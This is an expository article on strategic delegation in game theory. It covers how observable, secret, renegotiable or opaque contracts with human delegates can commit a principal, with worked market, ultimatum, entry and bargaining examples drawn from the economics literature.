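# Commitment through delegation when the contract is secret, renegotiable or imperfectly observed

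## How a delegate's contract can commit its principal

In strategic delegation, a person, firm or government (the principal) hands a decision to someone else (the delegate, or agent) in order to change how an opponent behaves. It is a topic in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. A principal can be better off with a delegate who does not share its aims than deciding for itself, because the opponent knows whom it is facing and acts accordingly. The principal uses a delegation contract to set what the delegate earns for each result, or what the delegate must do.

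The idea goes back to Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), whose first example involves a contract with an outsider rather than a delegate. A buyer values a house at $20,000, and the seller knows this. The buyer wants to pay only $16,000, but announcing that he will go no higher doesn't help, since both men know he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He gains from the bet because it makes the higher prices worse for him. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this, and can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

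A bargaining agent can commit its principal in two ways. The agent may carry instructions that nobody can change in time, as when a board authorises a purchase at $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Or the agent may have incentives of its own. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the motorist it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

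Schelling called a commitment "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it. He also noticed a weakness in his own example. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The third party does better by accepting, so the bet may well be cancelled. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, reduce Schelling's requirements to two: a commitment must be irreversible, and the rival must learn of it reliably.

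### Equilibrium, and threats that nobody would carry out

Schelling explained his ideas through examples and left the general theory to others. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argues that Schelling's emphasis on timing and commitment helped push John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten towards the tools that game theorists now use. This section uses three of them. A *best reply* is a plan that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other players' plans. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of plans, one for each player, in which every plan is a best reply to the rest, so no player gains by changing alone. The third tool, *subgame perfection*, is easiest to explain with an example.

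Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, use a small bargaining game. Player 1 makes either a low offer, which would leave him $5 and player 2 $1, or a high offer, which would leave him $1 and player 2 $5. Player 2 accepts or refuses, and if she refuses, both get nothing. Suppose player 2 plans to refuse a low offer and accept a high one. Player 1's best reply is then the high offer, and player 2 loses nothing by her plan because she never receives a low offer. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on a threat that player 2 would not carry out if she did receive a low offer, since $1 is better than nothing.

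Subgame perfection rules this out. It requires each plan to be a best reply from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. In practice, this means solving the game backwards from its last move. Player 1 can work out that player 2 would accept $1, and so offers $1.

Suppose player 2 hires a delegate and player 1 reads the contract. The delegate earns a fee only by refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. The delegate's best reply to a low offer is therefore to refuse it, so the threat of refusal, which was empty when player 2 made it, is now credible. Player 1 makes the high offer. Player 2 collects $5 less the fee and the cost of hiring, and gains from delegating as long as those two total less than $4.

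Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, applied this reasoning to competition between firms. In one example, firm B has a monopoly, and firm A will enter the market only if it expects B not to fight. Once A has entered, B makes more profit by accommodating it than by fighting, so if B cares only about profit, A enters. But if A knows that B's managers prefer to fight, it stays out and B keeps its monopoly. Firms that care only about profit therefore do not always earn the most profit.

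### One market, worked through

*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) and *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) turned the argument into a model of managers' pay. A simple numerical example of a market shows how it works.

Two firms sell the same product, and their margin on each unit (price minus unit cost) is 12 minus their total output. If firm 1 makes q₁ units and firm 2 makes q₂, firm 1's profit is q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂). Firm 1's best reply to q₂ is (12 − q₂)/2, and firm 2's best reply to q₁ is (12 − q₁)/2. Both formulas hold only when each firm makes 4 units. The margin is then 4, and each firm earns 16. This is the Cournot outcome, which occurs when neither firm can see or respond to the other's choice.

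Suppose that firm 1's owner hires a manager, pays him on profit plus 3 for each unit sold, and shows firm 2 the contract. The manager now behaves as if each unit cost 3 less than it does, so his best reply becomes (15 − q₂)/2. Firm 2's best reply is unchanged. The best replies intersect where firm 1 produces 6 units and firm 2 produces 3. The margin is then 3 per unit, so firm 1 earns 18 and firm 2 earns 9.

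The bonus does not use up the owner's gain, because only the marginal incentive has to be generous. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers will work for whatever they could earn elsewhere, so the owner can scale the variable part of the pay and set the fixed part to leave the manager with just that amount.

A bonus of 3 is also the best choice for firm 1. With a bonus of t per unit, firm 1 produces 4 + 2t/3, firm 2 produces 4 − t/3, and firm 1's profit is 16 + 4t/3 − 2t²/9, which is highest at t = 3. The outputs are then 6 and 3, the same as if firm 1 had fixed its output first and firm 2 had seen it and responded. This is called the Stackelberg outcome, after the economist who analysed such leadership in 1934. As Fershtman and Judd put it, the owner acts as a Stackelberg leader towards the rival's manager.

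Firm 1 gains only because firm 2 cuts its output from 4 to 3. If firm 2 did not know about the bonus and kept making 4, firm 1's manager would make 5.5 and firm 1 would earn 13.75, less than it earned without any bonus. Once firm 2 is making 3, firm 1's owner would prefer to cut firm 1's output to 4.5, for a profit of 20.25. The contract is valuable because it keeps the manager from making that cut.

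In Fershtman and Judd's model, the manager maximises a weighted average of profit and sales revenue, with weight α on profit. An α below 1 is equivalent to a bonus per unit of (1 − α) times the unit cost, so the same arithmetic applies. The main difference is that both owners write contracts, at the same time, and each manager sees the other's contract before choosing an output. If the rival's bonus is t₂, firm 1's best bonus is (12 − t₂)/4, so both owners choose a bonus of 2.4. Each firm makes 4.8 units, the margin falls to 2.4, and each firm earns 11.52, compared with 16 if neither had delegated.

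The table gives firm 1's profit first, with each bonus at its best level for the case.

| | Firm 2 does not delegate | Firm 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 does not delegate** | 16 / 16 | 9 / 18 |
| **Firm 1 delegates** | 18 / 9 | 11.52 / 11.52 |

Firm 1 earns more by delegating, both when firm 2 doesn't delegate (18 against 16) and when it does (11.52 against 9). The same is true for firm 2, so both delegate and earn 11.52 each, though they would earn 16 each if neither could delegate. Gori and Sodini, in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, describe delegation under quantity competition as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's better choice leaves both worse off. Customers benefit because they get 9.6 units instead of 8 and pay less for each.

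The direction of this effect depends on how the rival responds. When firms with somewhat different products compete in prices, a rival responds to a higher price by raising its own, so an owner wants a manager who is less keen on sales. Fershtman and Judd find that both firms then charge more and earn more. Sklivas also finds that delegation moves quantity competition towards perfect competition and price competition towards collusion. In the quantity model, the distortion of managers' pay shrinks towards zero as the number of firms grows.

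The result also depends on what kinds of contract owners can write. Suppose demand and costs are certain, and an owner can simply order the manager to make 4 units. A manager under such an order does not react to the rival's contract, so the rival gains nothing from a distorted one, and the plain Cournot outcome is an equilibrium again. Fershtman and Judd concede this, and even think owners would tend towards that outcome, since both earn more there. They reply that real owners face uncertain markets and want managers who can adjust to what they find. That seems right as a description of firms, but it means that the profit of 11.52 depends on managers having discretion, because a rival's contract can influence a manager's output only if the manager is free to adjust it.

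The most important assumption is that each manager knows the other's contract. Fershtman and Judd defend it by arguing that firms seldom change such contracts, that rivals would learn one another's incentives through repeated dealings, and that every owner wants the rival to know its manager's contract. The last argument is weaker than it looks, because an owner who would profit from being believed has reason to announce a bonus of 3 whether or not one exists, and the rival knows this. Koçkesen and Ok think outsiders can't observe most real contracts, and they consider this a serious problem for the applied work built on the 1987 models.

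### The two-quantity game

The market example has a continuum of outputs and two layers of decisions. A smaller game makes it easier to study what happens when observation goes wrong. Huck and Müller, who ran experiments on this question, reduced the market to two actions for each player. S is the quantity the player would produce in the Stackelberg outcome, and C is the quantity in the Cournot outcome. S is larger than C for the leader and smaller than C for the follower. The leader's payoff is listed first.

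| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80 / 2.40 | 1.60 / 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40 / 3.20 | 3.20 / 4.80 |

The leader in this game commits by moving first, without a delegate. A visible contract that pays a delegate his fee only if he plays S would have the same effect, so the game shows commitment in its simplest form.

In the first case, the two choose simultaneously. If the follower plays S, the leader gets 6.40 from C and 4.80 from S. If the follower plays C, the leader gets 3.20 from C and 1.60 from S. C is therefore dominant for the leader, meaning it is better whatever the follower does. The follower can see this, so she expects C and plays C too, which gives her 4.80 instead of 3.20. The leader then gets 3.20.

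If the follower instead sees the leader's action perfectly before choosing, its best reply is S after S (2.40 against 0.80) and C after C (4.80 against 3.20). The leader therefore gets 4.80 from S and 3.20 from C, so it picks S, even though S is dominated in simultaneous play. The difference of 1.60 is the commitment value, defined as the leader's payoff with commitment minus its payoff from simultaneous play.

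This version has a second Nash equilibrium in pure strategies (plans that involve no randomising). The follower plays C whatever he sees, and the leader, expecting this, plays C too. This equilibrium has the same flaw as the refusal of the $1, because if the leader did play S, the follower would give up 1.60 by sticking to C. Subgame perfection therefore rules it out and leaves only the Stackelberg outcome.

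The follower earns 4.80 when he cannot observe the leader's move and 2.40 when he observes it perfectly, so being able to observe hurts him. Schelling made the general point that an advantage may go to the party who is known to be out of reach of messages, since nobody can deter him by sending one. The leader is always tempted to play C, because he would earn 6.40 by doing so if he were sure that the follower would play S. His commitment therefore depends on the follower's being able to detect that choice.

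### Where the commitment can give way

Schelling's two requirements cover several distinct problems, and they need separate treatment because the remedies differ.

The opponent may know that a delegate is playing but not know the terms of the contract. According to Koçkesen and Ok, Michael Katz proved in 1991 that secret contracts of this kind do not change the set of Nash equilibrium outcomes. Or the terms may be public, but the principal and delegate may still be free to rewrite them, as when the seller pays the third party to forget the bet. A contract can have either defect without the other. In *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, Gerratana and Koçkesen classify contracts with third parties both by whether they are observable and by whether they can be renegotiated.

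The leader's advantage also depends on how accurately the follower observes the leader's action. Suppose the follower receives a signal that is usually right but occasionally names the wrong action. Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 that, if the players do not randomise, any chance of error, however small, eliminates the leader's advantage in games like the one above. A signal that fails to arrive is different, because the follower then knows that he has learned nothing. In Schelling's example, two people bargain by post, each bound from the moment of signing, and their letters cross, committing them to incompatible prices.

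Finally, the follower may have to spend money, or hours reading a filing, to get the information. A follower who is already sure that the leader has played S has little reason to do so. But if the leader expects the follower not to check, C is again the leader's better choice.

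## Theory: contracts the other side never sees

A firm usually knows that a hired manager runs its competitor, but not what that manager earns per sale. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract can still commit the principal when the other side cannot see it. He answered that it cannot in a benchmark case, where the game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with delegates as without them. In this benchmark, everybody must know that some contract solves the usual problems of effort and risk between principal and delegate, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort.

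### A bonus that nobody can see

In the market example, a visible bonus of 3 per unit led firm 1 to make 6 units and firm 2 to make 3. Now suppose that firm 2 cannot see the contract but expects the same bonus, and so still makes 3. Firm 1's owner can write any contract she likes without changing that. She would rather make 4.5 units, for a profit of 20.25 instead of 18, and a manager paid on profit alone will choose that amount. So she leaves the bonus out. Firm 2 can work this out, so it has no reason to expect 6 units.

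If firm 2 expects 4.5 units, it makes 3.75, and the owner then wants 4.125, so the expectation is again wrong. The only expectation the owner would fulfil is 4 units, the Cournot output. Whatever firm 2 makes, firm 1's profit is highest at an output of (12 − q₂)/2, while a manager with a bonus of t makes (12 + t − q₂)/2. The best secret bonus is therefore zero for every q₂. The visible bonus was worth paying because firm 2 cut its output in response, and firm 2 cannot respond to a bonus it has not seen.

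The general proof works the same way. An opponent who cannot see the contract cannot make his play depend on it, so the principal can take his play as given. She writes terms that make the delegate play a best reply for her, because anything else would earn her less. The opponent plays a best reply to what the delegate does. Each side's play is then a best reply to the other's under the principals' own payoffs, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the game without delegates. Conversely, given any Nash equilibrium of that game, the principal can write a contract that makes the delegate play her part in it, and nobody gains by deviating.

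Koçkesen and Ok explain that when both sides choose at the same time and the game has a single Nash equilibrium, delegation under a secret contract does not change the outcome. Secrecy therefore removes the whole effect of delegation in Fershtman and Judd's quantity model, because that effect came from each manager knowing the other's bonus.

In that model, each firm earns 11.52 when contracts are visible and 16 when they are secret, because secrecy leads both owners to set the bonus at zero. Owners who compete in quantities would therefore gain from a rule that kept both firms' contracts confidential, while owners who compete in prices would lose, because visible contracts allow them to charge more.

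### Terms written for another purpose

Katz expected the conditions of his benchmark to fail in most firms. He showed that when they do, contract terms that the principal writes only to share risk or to motivate the delegate may also commit her.

Suppose that in the market example firm 1's manager also has to visit customers, and the owner cannot check whether he does. The cheapest way to get the visits made is a commission of 1.5 per unit, and they are valuable enough for her to pay it. Firm 2 never sees the contract, but it knows the trade and can infer the commission. It therefore expects 5 units from firm 1 and makes 3.5 itself. Firm 1 earns 17.5 before the costs and benefits of the visits, compared with 16 without a commission. Firm 2 can believe the commission is in place because the owner would lose by secretly removing it.

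The owner does not choose the size of this effect, or even its direction. If the terms that best handled effort and risk made the manager cautious, so that he behaved as though each unit cost 1.5 more than it does, firm 1 would make 3 units, firm 2 would make 4.5, and firm 1's profit would fall to 13.5. Katz's exception means that secret contracts can affect competition, but it gives a principal much less control than Schelling's buyer had, because the buyer could pick the price at which his bet would bind him.

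Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, describe situations in which delegation benefits the principal even though the other side does not observe it and the players could have played for themselves. They find that whether delegation can help depends on the probability that the other side observes it, whether play can repeat, and the type of delegation. They distinguish incentive delegation, in which the principal sets the delegate's pay and lets him choose what to do, from instructive delegation, in which she tells him what to do in each situation.

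The market example shows how much a chance of being observed can matter. Let p be the probability that firm 2 reads firm 1's contract before choosing its output, and suppose firm 1's manager does not know whether firm 2 has read it. The contract leads the manager to produce q. Firm 2 produces (12 − q)/2 if it has read the contract. If it has not, it expects firm 1 to produce q* and so produces (12 − q*)/2. Firm 1's expected profit is then q × [6 − q + (pq + (1 − p)q*)/2]. The owner sets the bonus so that the manager chooses the q that maximizes this profit, taking q* as given. In equilibrium firm 2's expectation is correct, so q* equals q. Together, these two conditions give q = 12/(3 − p).

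| Chance that firm 2 reads the contract | Firm 1's bonus | Firm 1's output | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 4.14 | 16.27 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 4.8 | 17.28 |
| 100% | 3 | 6 | 18 |

A 50% chance that the contract leaks preserves about two thirds of the gain from a public contract, and a small chance preserves a little of it. The gain shrinks gradually as a leak becomes less likely, but this result depends on the assumption that firm 2 always knows whether it has read the contract and never misreads it.

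### Threats that cost nothing to write down

By Katz's theorem, secret contracts do not change the set of Nash outcomes. In sequential games, that set often includes outcomes that subgame perfection rules out because they rest on empty threats. A secret contract can make the threat behind such an outcome credible. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) grant that the intuition against secret contracts may be convincing, but warn that the formal analysis is less obvious, and point to an ultimatum game that Fershtman and Kalai analysed.

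The reason is that a bonus of 3 distorts the manager's output every day it is in force, so the owner always gains by secretly removing it, whereas a threat that works is never carried out. The contract behind the threat changes what the delegate would do in a situation that does not arise, so the principal gains nothing by secretly writing a milder one.

Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008) state this as a restriction in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*. A secret contract can make the delegate act against the principal's interest only at points that play does not reach, because anywhere else the two could share a larger surplus by changing the terms. If play did reach such a point, both would want to change the terms then, so the argument assumes that they cannot.

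In the two-quantity game, when the follower sees the leader's quantity perfectly, the Stackelberg outcome gives the leader 4.80 and the follower 2.40. In the other Nash equilibrium, the follower always plays C, and the leader gets 3.20 and the follower 4.80. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium.

Now suppose the follower hires a delegate who is paid only if he plays C. The leader sees the delegate but not the contract. If the leader is sure of the terms, he plays C. The follower then collects 4.80 less the cost of hiring, and she has no reason to cheat on the contract, because C is her own best reply to C. The leader also plays C if he is unsure of the terms but puts a probability w of less than one half on a delegate who simply does what is best for the follower. In that case S earns him 4.80w + 1.60(1 − w), which is less than the 3.20 he gets from C.

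So the secret contract helps the player who moves second and removes the leader's commitment value of 1.60. Koçkesen and Ok reach the same conclusion about leader-follower competition more broadly. The leader has no reason to hire a delegate, and the follower generally does.

Vickers's firm B, which kept firm A out by employing managers who like to fight, is in a similar position because it moves after A decides whether to enter. In an entry game that Gerratana and Koçkesen use, the entrant gets 0 if it stays out, gains 2 if it enters and the incumbent accommodates it, and loses 1 if it enters and the incumbent fights. It stays out if it thinks the chance of a fight is at least two thirds. A secret contract that rewards fighting can support that belief, and the incumbent doesn't have to fight if the entrant stays out.

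### The ultimatum game with hidden terms

The claim that a secret contract "can support" an outcome is weak, because it is also possible that the delegating player writes no such contract and the opponent expects none. Koçkesen and Ok illustrate this with their ultimatum game, in which player 1 makes a low or high offer and player 2 accepts or refuses it.

Player 2 may play for herself or hire a delegate. Player 1 sees whether she has hired one but doesn't see the contract. As before, hiring costs her less than $4 in total. The contract can be tough or weak. The tough contract pays the delegate a fee if he refuses a low offer or accepts a high one. The weak contract pays the fee if he accepts either offer, so he does what player 2 would have done herself. The table lists player 1's payoff first, then player 2's payoff before hiring costs.

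| | Player 1 offers low | Player 1 offers high |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 2 plays for herself** | 5 / 1 | 1 / 5 |
| **Delegate with the weak contract** | 5 / 1 | 1 / 5 |
| **Delegate with the tough contract** | 0 / 0 | 1 / 5 |

When player 1 meets a delegate, a high offer earns him $1 for certain. A low offer earns $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough. He therefore prefers the low offer if he thinks the chance of a weak contract is more than one in five, and the high offer if he thinks it is less.

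This produces two families of equilibria. In one, player 2 does not hire a delegate, player 1 makes a low offer, and she takes her $1. If she did hire, player 1 would think the delegate had a weak contract with a probability of at least one fifth, and he would make a low offer often enough to make hiring unprofitable. If hiring costs $1 in all, he would have to offer low at least three-quarters of the time. With a weak contract, she would then expect at most (¾ × $1) + (¼ × $5) − $1 = $1, which is no more than she gets by playing for herself.

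In the other family, player 2 hires an agent and chooses the tough contract at least four times in five, and player 1 makes the high offer. Player 2 ends up with $5 less her costs, or $4 in the same example. She can sometimes choose the weak contract because both contracts pay her the same when the offer is high.

Both families are sequential equilibria, which means that the players' beliefs fit together and that each player acts sensibly given those beliefs at every point, including points that play does not reach. The theory so far gives no reason to expect one family over the other.

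### What hiring tells the other side

Koçkesen and Ok think that the equilibria without hiring are unreasonable. Their argument uses *forward induction*, or reading a player's earlier choice as evidence of what she intends to do next. They illustrate this with a borrowed coordination game. Player 1 can take a sure 2 or enter a game in which each player picks one of two options. If both pick the first, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. If both pick the second, these payoffs are reversed, and a mismatch gives both nothing. If player 1 turns down the 2, she must be aiming for the 3, since any other outcome gives her less than she gave up. Player 2 should infer this and pick the first option too.

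Hiring a delegate can also signal that the contract is tough. Player 2 gets $1 if she plays for herself. If she hires a delegate on a weak contract and player 1 knows it, he makes the low offer and she gets $1 minus her costs, so she has no reason to hire on those terms. Yet the equilibria without hiring require player 1 to suspect a weak contract if she does hire. If he instead considers why she paid for a delegate, he will conclude that the contract is tough and make the high offer, and she will then want to hire.

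Player 1 might dismiss a surprising move as a slip and learn nothing from it, or he might decide that he was wrong about which equilibrium they were playing, which David Kreps called the "mistaken theory" view. Koçkesen and Ok prefer the second explanation here because hiring someone takes time, money and thought, so people rarely do it by accident. They formalize it as *well-supported equilibrium*, which requires a surprised player's beliefs and next moves to match some equilibrium in which the surprising move would have been expected, if one exists. In the ultimatum game, player 1 makes the high offer in every equilibrium with a delegate. He must therefore also make it after an unexpected hiring, which rules out the equilibria without hiring.

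But the table also supports a serious counterargument. The weak contract is never worse for player 2 than the tough one, and it is better by $1 if the offer is low. Since player 1 cannot see which she signs, she might as well sign the weak one. If player 1 reasons this way, he rules out the tough contract and makes a low offer to any delegate, so hiring is pointless. Koçkesen and Ok accept that this reasoning, which game theorists call the iterated elimination of weakly dominated strategies, rules out their hiring equilibria.

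So the other side, seeing the same delegate, can reasonably conclude either that the contract is tough, because the principal would not have paid for a weak one, or that it is weak, because she would not have bothered to write a tough one.

Koçkesen and Ok reply that a slight chance of the contract being observed is enough to answer this objection. Suppose player 1 reads the contract with some small probability p and otherwise makes the high offer. The tough contract brings player 2 $5 whether or not he reads it. The weak contract brings her $5 if he does not and $1 if he does, which is $4p less on average. The tough contract is then strictly better, and the hiring equilibrium survives the elimination. This seems a fair reply, because few contracts are perfectly safe from leaks. It also means that the commitment depends partly on a small amount of visibility.

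Small mistakes can also break the tie, but their effect depends on which of Fershtman and Kalai's types of delegation is used. Suppose player 1 sometimes makes a low offer by accident. If player 2's delegate mechanically follows fixed orders, an order to accept everything is better for her than an order to refuse low offers, because it earns her the occasional $1. If she has given him a pay scheme instead, he chooses for himself and may also make mistakes. If the weak contract made him slightly more likely to refuse a high offer by mistake, it would cost her more than the occasional $1, and the tough contract would be better. Koçkesen and Ok note that a standard test based on such mistakes rules out neither family of equilibria in their game.

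A more practical weakness is that the delegate in this model has no use except to change the opponent's behaviour. He needs no skill and makes no effort, and hiring him is informative because player 2 could play just as well herself. In practice, people hire lawyers because they do not know the law, and shareholders hire managers because they cannot run a large company themselves. If player 2 might have hired a delegate just to save time, player 1 learns much less from seeing one. Katz's model has no option of playing without an agent, which seems a better description of large companies. A rival who sees that such a company has a manager learns nothing about how the owners pay him.

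The psychology also calls for some caution, because Koçkesen and Ok describe the experimental evidence on the coordination game as mixed and do not claim that their requirement is right for every game.

### How far the argument extends

Koçkesen and Ok prove their results for any finite game in which two players move in turn, each sees all earlier moves, and there is a single subgame perfect outcome. Only one player, the principal, can hire a delegate. If hiring is cheap enough, the payoffs she can reach with secret contracts, before hiring costs, are exactly her payoffs in the Nash equilibria of the original game where her opponent makes no empty threats and she gets at least as much as under subgame perfection.

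Hiring is cheap enough if it costs less than the gap between the principal's subgame perfect payoff and the next higher payoff on that list. In the ultimatum game, the gap is $5 − $1, which gives the $4 limit. Under the stricter requirement about surprises, the principal hires if and only if the list contains a payoff higher than her subgame perfect payoff. Player 1 in the ultimatum game would never hire, because he already gets $5, the most the game can give him.

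Visible hiring can matter even when the players choose at the same time, if the game has more than one Nash equilibrium. In the coordination game without the sure 2, Koçkesen and Ok find that the stricter requirement always selects the outcome the principal prefers. She may not need to hire anyone, because having the option is enough.

All this assumes that the contract can refer to everything that happens. Gerratana and Koçkesen consider a principal who sees what her delegate did but not what he was responding to. In the ultimatum game, player 2 would learn whether the delegate accepted, but not which offer he had received. She can still make him reject low offers by letting him keep whatever the bargain would have brought her and charging him $3 more for accepting than for refusing. He then refuses an offer worth $1 and accepts one worth $5. She could not make him accept $1 and refuse $5,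 because with any charge low enough for him to accept $1, he would also accept $5.

More generally, they show that when a higher action becomes more attractive as the opponent's action rises, such contracts can support only Nash equilibria in which the delegate responds to a higher action by the opponent with an equal or higher one. Less informative contracts therefore allow fewer threats, even without renegotiation.

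Koçkesen (2007), in *Unobservable contracts as precommitments*, lets both players sign secret contracts. He finds that these contracts can support any Nash outcome of the original game that gives each player more than his individually rational payoff, the amount he can secure whatever the other player does. Some of these outcomes are better for both players than the subgame perfect outcome, so secret contracts can help players cooperate as well as gain an advantage.

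A loan shows how a secret contract with a single delegate can work as a commitment. If there is no loan, lender and borrower get 1 each. If the lender lends and the borrower repays, they get 2 each. If the borrower defaults, he gets 3 and the lender gets 0, unless the lender sues, which leaves the borrower with 0 and the lender with −1. Because suing would leave the lender worse off, the borrower would default, so the lender does not lend. Now suppose the lender delegates to an agent who earns his fee only by collecting the debt or suing for it. If the borrower expects those terms, he repays. Because the agent then never has to sue, the lender gains nothing by secretly softening the contract. Both lender and borrower are better off than without a loan as long as the agent costs less than 1.

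If secret contracts can support almost any Nash outcome, an observer who knows that both sides have delegates can predict little about what will happen. The stricter requirement about surprises also helps less here. According to Koçkesen and Ok, it then implies only that at least one side will hire, and only if two further conditions hold. One of the players must be able to gain from an otherwise empty threat, and the game must have no equilibrium in which a player randomises between hiring and not hiring.

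### Delegates who are hard to read on purpose

In all of these models, the principal would gladly show her contract if she could do so convincingly. In a newer line of work, she prefers to keep it hidden. Konrad and Thum (2020), in *Equilibrium opacity in ultimatum‐offer bargaining*, study a seller and a buyer who know each other's valuations but can send delegates whose preferences are uncertain. The delegate is no tougher than the principal on average, only harder to predict.

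Suppose, for example, that an asset is worth 12 to the buyer and nothing to the seller, and that the seller names a take-it-or-leave-it price. If the buyer negotiates herself, he asks for 12 and she gains nothing. Suppose instead that she sends a delegate who is equally likely to be willing to pay up to 12 + a or up to 12 − a, and the seller cannot tell which. His best price is either 12 − a, which always sells, or 12 + a, which sells half the time and brings in (12 + a)/2 on average. When a is at most 4, the lower price earns him at least as much as the higher one. If the buyer chooses an a of 4, the seller can do no better than ask for 8. At that price the sale is certain and she gains 4.

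The buyer must not make *a* too large. If *a* is 5, the seller earns 7 from the safe price and 8.50 on average from the risky price of 17, so he asks for 17. Her delegate agrees half the time, and she then pays 5 more than the asset is worth to her.

Opacity helps the side that responds to an offer. Konrad and Thum let both sides choose how opaque to be and find many equilibria. In a large set of them, the buyer does better than she would without delegates, and a sale is no less likely.

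Lamprecht and Thum (2022), in *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision*, apply the idea to a public good, such as a climate project, where the size of the project is also negotiable. The responder can supply the good more cheaply, and the other side offers a payment for supplying a certain amount. The responder's delegate is equally likely to have a private political cost or benefit of α per unit. An offer that both types of delegate would accept has to cover the higher cost. The responder doesn't bear the political cost herself, so she gains α on every unit and always benefits from a little opacity.

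Unlike in the sale, delegation here reduces the total gain. The offer-maker acts as if each unit costs more than it does, so he asks for a smaller project than would be best for the two sides together. The two sides still always reach an agreement, even when both send opaque delegates. The responder's gain is also limited if the offer-maker could supply the good himself at only slightly higher cost, because beyond that limit he would rather do so.

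Secrecy succeeds in these models only because one important thing stays public. In Lamprecht and Thum's model, the offer-maker does not know the delegate's type but does know α, the degree of uncertainty. If α were hidden, the buyer in the example above would face the same problem as with the tough and weak contracts. At a price of 8, a plain delegate, who shares her valuation, would serve her as well as an opaque one. At a price of 10 he would serve her better, because he would always accept and save her 2, while the opaque delegate would accept only half the time. A suspicious seller would therefore expect the plain delegate and ask for 12.

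The responder therefore needs to make it obvious that her delegate is unpredictable. Lamprecht and Thum suggest appointing someone without a public record, or designing a decision procedure for a group of delegates. The other side can observe either without learning what the delegates will accept.

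## Theory: contracts that can be rewritten after signing

The discussion so far has assumed that principals and delegates keep to the contracts they sign. But they can usually change a contract if both agree, and the opponent's move may give them a good reason to.

In the ultimatum game, the tough contract pays player 2's delegate a fee only if he refuses a low offer or accepts a high one. Suppose the contract is public, the fee is $0.50, and player 1 makes a low offer anyway. If the delegate refuses it, he earns $0.50 and player 2 loses $0.50. If he accepts, the bargain brings in $1, so the two of them can gain $1 in total by changing the terms. Player 2 could offer him $0.90 to accept, which would leave him $0.40 better off and her $0.60 better off.

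Player 1 anticipates this, so he makes the low offer, and player 2 has no reason to hire a delegate. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, show that it makes no difference whether player 1 can read the contract, as long as the contract can refer to everything that happens and nothing impedes renegotiation. In general, a player needs a contract to back up a threat only if carrying out the threat would hurt her side, and in that case she and her delegate would both rather change the contract.

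Other kinds of commitment are harder to undo than contracts. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments*, a paper on debt contracts, contrasts contracts with capital investment. A firm that has built a large factory is stuck with it, but it can drop a contract as soon as the other party agrees. The paper also points out that most early models, including those of Fershtman and Judd and of Sklivas, ignored this possibility.

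### Before or after the opponent moves

The damage renegotiation does to the commitment depends on when it happens and, in some cases, on whether the opponent sees it. If the parties to the contract change it in public before the opponent moves, the commitment stands because the opponent responds to the final version.

A secret change before the opponent moves is more harmful, because a published contract that the parties can secretly replace is no better than a secret one. If firm 1's owner in the market example can secretly replace her manager's published bonus of 3 per unit with higher fixed pay, firm 2 ignores the bonus, and each firm produces the Cournot output of 4.

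The threat in the ultimatum game can still work if the contract can be changed secretly at this stage, just as it can when the contract itself is secret. Player 2 wants to soften the terms only after a low offer arrives. Player 1 has already moved by then, so it doesn't matter whether he sees the change.

The table assumes that principal and delegate know the same things, can write terms for every event, and can pay each other and renegotiate at no cost.

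| | Opponent sees the change | Opponent does not see the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the opponent moves** | The final contract commits the principal | The bonus in the market example loses its effect, but a threat that nobody expects to carry out can survive |
| **After the opponent moves, before the delegate responds** | The threat fails | The threat fails |

A commitment in the bottom row survives only if something stops the principal and delegate from making a deal that would benefit both. One of them may not know enough to be sure of gaining from it, or the deal may take time. Gerratana and Koçkesen also describe a model by Bensaid and Gary-Bobo (1993) in which the two sides can't freely pay each other, so one can't compensate the other for agreeing.

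### Workers who cannot check the firm's costs

Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, considers a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out. The contract encourages the firm to keep production high if the competitor enters, which would make entry unprofitable. As Gerratana and Koçkesen describe the timing, the potential entrant reads the contract and decides whether to enter. The firm then learns something that its workers' union does not know, and the union offers it a new contract.

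If the firm and its workers have the same information, Dewatripont finds that their contract cannot deter entry, because they agree to cut production once the competitor has arrived. If one side has private information, production can stay above the level that would otherwise be best for them. Dewatripont notes that private information usually hurts contracting parties who want to share risk, but can help them commit against an outsider.

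Gerratana and Koçkesen analyse a version of their entry game with a similar structure. As before, the entrant gains 2 if the incumbent accommodates it (here, by cutting output) and loses 1 if the incumbent fights. The incumbent's costs may now be low or high, and only the incumbent finds out which. Suppose the incumbent gains 1 by cutting output if its costs are low and 5 if they are high, and has agreed to compensate its workers for any cut in output.

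If the compensation is 6, the incumbent would never cut output under the contract, so the workers would never receive anything. After entry, the incumbent can offer them 0.50 for permission to cut output. Both sides gain from this deal whatever the incumbent's costs are, so the workers agree without needing to know them. The entrant foresees this, so the contract does not deter entry.

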